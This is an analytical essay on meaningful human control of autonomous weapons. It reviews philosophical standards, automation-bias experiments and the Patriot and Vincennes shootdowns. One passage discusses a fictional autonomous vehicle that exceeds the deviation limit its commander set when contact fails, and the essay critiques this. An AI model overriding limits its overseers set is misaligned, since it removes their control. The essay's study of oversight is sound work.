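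This argument applies only where delay is harmful, and sometimes the machine creates the urgency. Trabucco imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It prompts its operator for permission to strike, but fires with one second left while the operator is still thinking, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco uses the case to ask what the designers and planners should have done earlier, but nobody in it needed to hurry. The deadline marked the end of the best conditions for a strike, and the operator could have let the vehicle go. Officers on a ship under missile attack do not have that option, but they can still exercise their judgement earlier, when they set the weapon's limits.

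### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on the philosophy of free will to define when control is meaningful. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may act on reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to people and machines acting together.

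They call the first condition tracking. The whole arrangement, including operators and equipment, must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which is to ask what would happen if the facts were different. If there are children at the target, the system should register them, and if there are none, it should not report any. When it registers children, the commander's reason for sparing them should also change what the system does. The system need not be perfect, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

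Good results do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new photographs correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing fails because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

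A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage, the weapon's behavior reflects her reasons and she understands what she is doing. A court could convict her because she has control.

### Approval without control, and control without approval

Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers. Suppose an operator has to approve each strike. Her screen shows the word "tank" but no picture, and she has eight seconds to decide. She approves the strike, as she has thirty times before, and the weapon destroys a bulldozer that was clearing rubble from a road.

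The strike could not have happened without her. But neither she nor the weapon could respond to the fact that made the strike wrong, so tracking fails. If nobody had warned her about bulldozers, and the engineers who knew about them assumed the army would deal with the problem, tracing fails too.

A commander might instead launch the same weapon without approving individual strikes. He has watched it confuse tanks with bulldozers in trials. He sends it over a salt flat at two in the morning for twenty minutes, after patrols have confirmed that no roads, farms or building sites are within range. If they had found any, he would have used another weapon. He understands the risk and accepts that he must answer for it. By the standards of tracking and tracing, he arguably has more control than the operator who pressed the button.

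His control depends on the salt flat staying as the patrols found it. If a bulldozer arrives at ten past two to free a stuck lorry, the weapon will attack the bulldozer.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance in space and time. They also allow designers to change the environment instead of the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. But they doubt another scholar's suggestion that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough by itself. A general would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it is used, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators, among other things, and she may not be able to do this even if the procedures require it.

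### Judgement before activation

Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems to make earlier judgement more than a formality. Commanders and experts would authorise a set of future actions while they still have time to think, much as patients can write an advance care directive that sets out how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. The commanders and experts would first work with the system in development, exercises and simulation. Engineers would slow down a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea vehicle on a long patrol. The American think tank CNAS (2015) had likewise treated design, testing and training as part of keeping weapons controllable.

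The analogy is imperfect because patients make directives about their own bodies, while commanders make decisions about other people, who have not agreed to them. In both cases, circumstances may also arise that the person making the directive did not imagine. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and her method does not set the legal or ethical limits that a particular directive would need.

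Wood goes further and defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He argues that people can control them beforehand through operational constraints, which limit the weapon's equipment, range, area and time of use, and targeting parameters, which specify what it must detect before it attacks. For example, a commander could require matching readings from several sensors, or load a list of markings that identify things the weapon must never strike. Wood thinks people must set the rules the weapon follows but need not be present when it fires. He thinks that demanding direct control over every attack amounts to a disguised ban on such weapons, and would also rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

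Wood rejects tracking as a requirement for control. A thermostat does not respond to a visiting colleague's medical condition, which could make them fall ill in a cold office, but its owner still controls it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count people as part of the system that has to respond. The owner could satisfy tracking by remembering the colleague and changing the setting. Following Wood's own advice, such as using the anti-tank weapon at night and away from farms, is also a good way to satisfy tracking.

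The real disagreement is over how much "control" should imply. Wood thinks that a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun and uses that control negligently. This is hard to reconcile with his other requirement, that users know a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its results. If the gunman has control, showing that a weapon is under control is little evidence that anyone used judgement. Wood also qualifies his defence heavily. He assumes that states act in good faith, excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, and calls for narrow limits on area and time. He does not claim that armed forces should use every weapon that passes his test.

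Wood worries more about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons. He distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines that people offload their will to. He argues that someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the engagement in advance, while an officer who receives a recommendation can defer to it. But this contrast depends on how people use the equipment. A commander could copy last week's targeting parameters into an autonomous weapon without reading them, and Wood accepts that, with good design and training, decision support can improve a person's judgement.

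### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the concept of meaningful human control. They think it assumes a human supervisor who watches closely and can intervene, and that such supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. Their alternative follows mission command, in which leaders explain what they want and why, and trust subordinates to work out how. The machine would act by itself within the commander's intent, and could divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

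They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to notify her with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

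Hepworth and colleagues see this as the initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. The detour may well have been right, but she approved it too late to control it, and the vehicle had relaxed a limit she set for such a case. The vehicle's action is easy to forgive when the aim is to save a patient. But if an armed vehicle lost contact and went 7 per cent beyond its permitted area to reach a target, an inspector would record a breach whatever the commander said afterwards.

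The proposal also conflicts with tracing, which requires at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Hepworth and colleagues instead place accountability in the military unit as a whole and its established rules. Such a person may already be hard to find. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in military decisions as distributed across several places and networked systems. Finding that person will become harder if machines begin delegating to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to verify that a machine follows the same norms as a human subordinate.

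### Outcome standards and process standards

Decisions can be judged by their outcomes, such as the share of strikes that hit civilians, or by the process people and machines used to reach them, including who considered what and whether they had the information they needed. Arkin's argument relies on outcomes, and the dignity argument on process. Both matter in law, but proportionality is largely about process because it concerns the harm an attacker *expected*. A commander who made a careful and reasonable estimate may have acted lawfully even if the strike killed more civilians than she could have foreseen.

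Suppose that human crews and a machine each assess 1,000 vehicles in a trial. The crews wrongly attack 40 and the machine 15, so the machine easily meets a standard of doing no worse than people. Engineers then discover that every rocket launcher on the test range stood on a concrete pad and that the machine had learned to recognise concrete, so in a town it might attack every lorry parked on concrete. Despite its better score, the machine fails the process standard of tracking.

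The engineers can fix this fault by moving the launchers, retraining the machine and running the trial again. Even if the machine then made only 10 errors and responded to the right features, it could still fail tracing if no commander understood its remaining weaknesses, and it would fail Asaro's standard if nobody deliberated about the people it killed. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a former US Navy pilot and professor of robotics asked whether the debate should be about meaningful human certification instead of control. Certifying a weapon's error rate would address Arkin's argument, but it would not establish who had exercised judgement over the weapon's use.

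Measurements can therefore inform most of these arguments, but each one also contains a question of value.

| Argument | What researchers could measure | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | How quickly a commander's estimate of civilian presence goes out of date after activation | How much civilian harm a military advantage can justify |
| Responsibility gap | Whether commanders can predict the weapon's behaviour in trials, and who knew about its faults | Whether it is fair to punish someone for a risk they accepted |
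| Dignity | Whether someone had the time and information to consider the people at the target | Whether a human must consider each death at all |
| Performance | Errors by crews, machines and crews with machines on the same cases, and the number of attacks each carries out | Whether fewer deaths can justify a worse process |
| Speed | How many attacks get through because of the time a person takes to decide | How much extra danger soldiers should accept to keep a human decision |
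| Tracking | Whether the system's behaviour changes when testers alter one relevant fact at a time | Which moral reasons are relevant, and whose |
| Tracing | Whether any one person can explain the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use | How much understanding is enough |

People who disagree about performance can agree on a trial that would change their minds, but a trial can't settle a disagreement about dignity. Someone who believes that only a human may decide to kill would still believe it if the machine made no errors. Proof that an officer had thought hard about each death would likewise not persuade someone who cares only about how many people die.

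## How people respond to a machine's advice

Most arguments for keeping a person in the decision assume that they will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, often with pilots, and it can fail in two opposite ways. People may accept advice they should have rejected, which is called automation bias, or reject advice they should have followed, which is called algorithm aversion. Both errors make decisions less accurate, so both count as failures under a performance standard, whether or not the strike is legal or moral.

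### How automation bias arises

An officer who examines a blurred image of a vehicle without help has to look for evidence. She might count the wheels, compare the outline with a chart and ask whether anyone else has seen the vehicle. If software has already labelled it "launcher", she may only glance at the image for something that contradicts the label. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023).

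Checking also takes effort and rarely turns up a mistake. Suppose the software is right about 98 vehicles in 100 and a proper check takes four minutes. The officer would spend six hours and forty minutes checking all 100 to find two mistakes, and after a few weeks she would probably check less.

Better software can make people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, an operator might catch 8 of the 10 mistakes a tool makes in 100 cases, letting 2 through. If an upgrade cuts the mistakes to 2 but the operator has stopped looking, 2 still get through.

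An operator commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments on commission errors, in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues and others had paper ones. Crews with electronic checklists tended to follow the cues even when the cues were wrong. They also talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists. A second officer may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems if both officers rely on the same screen.

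Omission errors are harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing to check, as with the 388 vehicles the software didn't show the officer in the earlier example. Experience doesn't reliably help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that automation bias erodes a user's ability to control a system meaningfully. In terms of tracking, facts that should change the outcome may be available to the operator and still have no effect on it.

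### Algorithm aversion

People tend to trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. They also lose trust after seeing a machine fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Confidence in their own ability can also lower their trust. Researchers have partly blamed automation bias for Patriot batteries' attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, and algorithm aversion for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

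Kahn and colleagues point out that a person who is free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms, because she may follow good advice and reject bad advice. But clumsy attempts to reduce automation bias could cause aversion. If instructors keep telling a crew that the software makes mistakes, the crew may start to reject its correct recommendations too. The log would then show many overrides, which could be mistaken for independent judgement. To tell the difference, a reviewer would need to know which recommendations were right.

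### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, but those in Russia and China covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

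Participants began with five untimed practice rounds in which they were told whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds, and some features in the picture were partly or completely hidden. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from what the experimenters described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters also said that this adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them. Participants could then change their answer. In about a ninth of the rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

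People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

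The description of the adviser also mattered. People followed a well-tested human analyst most often, but if the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the algorithm. Those with little general trust in AI were hardly influenced by how well tested the algorithm was. More skilled participants were more independent. Those who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after more than 25% of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

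People who change their answer are relying on the adviser, which may or may not be a mistake. Someone who corrects a wrong answer after good advice has used the machine well. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was correct only about half the time and contained no useful information, even when the adviser was supposedly well tested. This makes it hard to tell whether a group that switched 16% of the time was sensibly sceptical or too reluctant to change their answers.

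Another result in the paper is better evidence of good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Those with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, although they may also differ in other ways.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

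The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the 516 trials counted, and the public in 9.0% of 1,592. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These percentages are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, so they understate how often people follow advice that is wrong. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the 870 trials where the advice was wrong. It predicts that cadets would follow such advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets still did much better, but a commander who took 3.9% as the chance that a cadet would accept a wrong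 identification would underestimate the risk by about half.

Even the 870 trials probably include some in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the algorithm agreed with it, so the participant could not switch to the wrong answer. A commander would most like to know how often people abandon a correct answer because of the machine's advice. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, dividing its predicted rate by its practice accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often this happens.

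| Trials included | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Public who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All counted trials, with right or wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only trials with wrong advice (predicted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only trials with wrong advice and a correct first answer (rough estimate) | about 11% | about 35% |

A more serious problem is that the figures for rejecting correct advice seem to include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm gave the same answer from the start. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of these should have come with the algorithm's advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds. The paper's count is 516, which suggests that almost none were excluded. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, saw that the algorithm had given the same answer and kept hers would then count as having rejected correct advice. The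 44% and 45% are therefore poor evidence for algorithm aversion and for the paper's finding that it was much more common than automation bias.

Cadets also responded more than young members of the public to what the experimenters said about the adviser. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when told it was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was not, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables put the overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the gap between the groups is similar. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given the information cadets had, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so a manufacturer's misleading label might influence cadets in the same way.

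It is unclear why the cadets did better. With two possible answers, an accuracy of 52% is barely better than chance, so a member of the public who deferred to the algorithm had little to lose. The regression took practice scores into account and found no significant effect, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, during which AI tools became much more common. The cadets were all at one American academy and mostly men, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women.

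The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. It also did not reproduce the stress of combat, since someone answering a survey for a small amount of course credit isn't exhausted or afraid, and no one dies if the answer is wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that military training caused the difference, and suggest also testing sergeants and officers in mid-career.

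### Random advice on whether to strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes feel more serious. They ran a simulated drone campaign with 135 students and then with 423 American adults online. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They learned that failing to kill enemies would also cost civilian lives, so never firing would not protect everyone.

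In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Half had a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they had answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. Participants then answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. In fact, it did not analyse the images, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds regardless of whether they were right.

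When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The final decision on whether to strike went against the participant's first identification in 61.9% of the students' disagreements with the robot and 66.7% of those online.

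A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than the same robot on a screen. Looking human also made little difference. In the online experiment, participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box, which is much closer to what an officer sees in targeting software.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot's advice made people less accurate, but deferring to it was more reasonable than the results suggest. Participants had only a brief memory to rely on, rated their confidence in it at about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Those who deferred had been less confident (about 49 to 50) than those who kept their own answer (about 66 to 67). Officers may also have to decide long before they learn whether they were right, if they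 ever do, but unlike the participants, they can often look at the image again or ask for a second source. The results therefore apply best to people who cannot check. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real targeting procedures.

The aircraft experiment also suggests that people defer more when they are unsure. Participants in the nine countries changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

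All of these experiments used an adviser that was right about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly use one that inaccurate. More accurate advisers are difficult to study because participants see too few mistakes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, so that there were enough mistakes to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. With a tool that errs in 2% of cases, a participant would need about 150 cases to see three mistakes. If people miss more errors when errors are rare, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, laboratory results may well underestimate automation bias with accurate tools.

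### Evidence from military settings

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest study of military personnel, found the opposite problem. Published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, it describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

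This is more relevant to targeting than a survey of students or the public, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But reluctance isn't always a mistake, because a soldier who demands more evidence from a machine before a strike that could kill a dozen civilians may be taking precautions that the law requires. The reluctance is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if following the advice would have been better. People may also be more careful in an experiment than they would be after reviewing 200 recommendations in a long week.

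*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes an Australian study in which participants on simulated battlefields chose whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in fairly simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. In an account of a related simulation, the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people may not consider such a tool's data at all. Ignoring a label does no harm if the target is obvious, but it could be disastrous if the label is the only sign that someone obscured by smoke is a medic.

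*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on a moral dilemma with no correct answer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human. They then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and chose from five possible answers. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, even at the expense of civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. The share who did so was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%).

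The adviser next recommended the opposite, losing more soldiers to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 ended up where they had started. These cadets seem to have responded to advice in general, since the robot had no special influence. But every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again. Even so, many answers depended on which advice came last, which is worrying for anyone who believes on moral grounds that a human must decide about life and death.

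These results are more consistent than they seem. The people who deferred most had little evidence of their own and thought the machine was competent. The Australians trusted what they could see, and the Israelis resisted most when civilians were at risk. Holbrook's participants showed some of the same caution. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian than one that it was hostile.

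### Remedies

Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. The cadets, who had received instruction in AI, followed wrong advice less often than the public. But once the regression separated cadets from the public, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets' advantage may have come from something else, such as the academy's selection of students or how seriously they took the task. The nine-country results also give reason for caution about short courses, since people with a modest background in AI relied on the algorithm more than those with almost none. A better test would train a random half of a class and later show both halves the same wrong recommendations.

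Another proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Participants in both the aircraft and the strike experiments did this, but Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot's answer differed. Committing first is therefore not enough to prevent automation bias. It may reduce the bias, but neither experiment can show whether it does, because neither included a group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals, a very different task from planning a strike.

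Recording an officer's first answer, before she sees the software's advice, is useful even if it does not improve her decision. A reviewer who sees only the final decision cannot tell whether she reached it herself or deferred to the software. With her first answer also in the log, the reviewer can see when the advice changed her mind and whether the change was right.

Explanations have somewhat better support. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants chose which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission and could accept or reject automated advice. They used the advice more accurately when the display was more transparent. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes how such a display can show, in a similar task, how much weight the software gave to each of a vehicle's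 capabilities and which vehicle it rated higher. A user who knows that the mission depends on stealth can then see if the software has given most weight to speed instead.

Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with the advice. In the Israeli study, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. But if explanations raise acceptance of correct and incorrect recommendations alike, people will reject fewer correct ones and accept more incorrect ones. Kahn and colleagues conclude from a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, that the most effective designs get users to verify the output independently. They also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know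 little about AI.

Software can also show a confidence figure with each recommendation. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, this information did not improve how accurately people used the advice, although one would expect it to help users save their effort for the doubtful cases. A confidence figure gives the user no separate evidence about the target, and it comes from the same software that may have made the mistake. The wolf classifier from the earlier example might have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf with 97% confidence, and a user would have had to look at the photograph to notice the mistake.

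## Supervising weapons that act faster than their operators

Looking at an image again takes time, and crews that defend ships and bases against missiles may have only a few seconds. The weapons they supervise can detect, classify and fire in less time than that. How much judgement a crew can exercise depends first on how much time remains after the weapon has detected and classified the target.

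### How much time is left for judgement

In an illustrative case, a ship's radar first picks up a missile 20 km away. The missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 22 seconds at 900 metres per second. The crew cannot use all of that time, because an interceptor has to meet the missile at a safe distance. If that distance is 3 km, the interceptor must reach the missile by the time it has flown 17 km. The example also allows five seconds to confirm the track, five to classify it, and five for the interceptor to fly 3 km at an average of 600 metres per second.

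| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the missile to cover 17 km | 57 s | 19 s |
| Detecting it and confirming the track | 5 s | 5 s |
| Classifying it | 5 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left for judgement | 42 s | 4 s |

Tripling the missile's speed removes about nine-tenths of the time for judgement, because the equipment still takes fifteen seconds. In the remaining four seconds, the operator has to notice the alert, read it, decide and press a button. Participants in the aircraft experiments had at least seven seconds, and they only had to choose between two answers on a survey. If the crew also reserves eight seconds to fire again after a miss, the slower missile leaves 34 seconds for judgement and the faster one leaves none.

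Detecting the missile earlier adds the most time. Radar data from another ship that extended detection to 40 km would add 22 seconds in the fast case, whereas software that classified the track in two seconds instead of five would add three seconds.

### What a veto is worth

In manual mode, the crew does most of the work in an engagement, including identifying the track and deciding to fire. Patriot has only a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can veto one.

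John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. A contractor engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse. The Army first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles because those engagements were too fast and complex for semi-automatic mode.

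If an inattentive operator does nothing, semi-automatic mode leaves the base undefended, while automatic mode lets the battery fire on a friendly aircraft that the computer has misidentified.

A veto is useful only if the operator can tell a bad engagement from a good one before time runs out. Suppose a battery is about to engage 95 missiles and 5 friendly aircraft. With a minute to judge each target, the operator might recognise four of the aircraft. With four seconds for each, she might save only one aircraft and let two missiles through by mistakenly vetoing their engagement.

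Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. This gives them a few more seconds to intervene, but it helps only if they learn something new in that time.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF had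 lost power without any warning to its pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence as their rules allowed.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. They had a minute, which is a long time in air defence, but little to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

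After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

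The standby arrangement had put a human decision back into an automatic process, but the same switch both prepared a launcher and permitted a launch. A log would record the order that made the shot possible, although the person who gave it had not decided to shoot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

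Figures from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, show why trust in the software seemed reasonable. In 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and almost certainly stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two wrongful engagements amount to one per 20,500 sorties. They also make up 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements. An operator who knew only the rate per sortie would have little reason to question an alert, but would want to check every time after learning the rate per engagement. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise error rate, but when friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the alerts.

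### The Vincennes shooting of 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that an operator labelled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after it took off from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had claimed it could.

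Aegis did record the altitude correctly. Its tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to about 13,500 feet, where the missile hit it. But shortly before the ship fired, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards them. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at the readout in front of him, which would have shown a climb. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers gave the order to fire.

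The equipment also produced misleading evidence. Another operator's IFF set displayed a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from a military aircraft back at the airfield, because the set kept receiving signals from its original range until the operator changed the setting by hand. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague then typed "F-14" next to the track on the ship's large screens, where the guess looked like data to anyone who read it. The same screens could not show altitude in real time.

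Algorithm aversion therefore describes only part of what happened. The Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a wrong classification. The Vincennes crew acted against correct altitude readings, but it also believed a false identification signal, which is closer to the Patriot error. An override count would not capture this, because there was no recommendation to override.

It is still unclear why several people remembered a descent. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way misperceives information that doesn't fit. The investigators' timeline also leaves open the possibility that they called up an old track number and read another aircraft's figures. The ship first tracked the airliner under the number 4474 and later under 4131. Two minutes before the shooting, an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away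 and flying at 448 knots. The operator who had announced the F-14 later recalled a speed of 445 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. But the timeline does not show that anyone else called up 4474, or that the distant aircraft was descending.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, in which case checking the altitude might have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its real altitude. If he was right, the crew would probably have fired anyway, and the more important decision was to treat an unidentified aircraft near a gunfight as hostile until proven otherwise.

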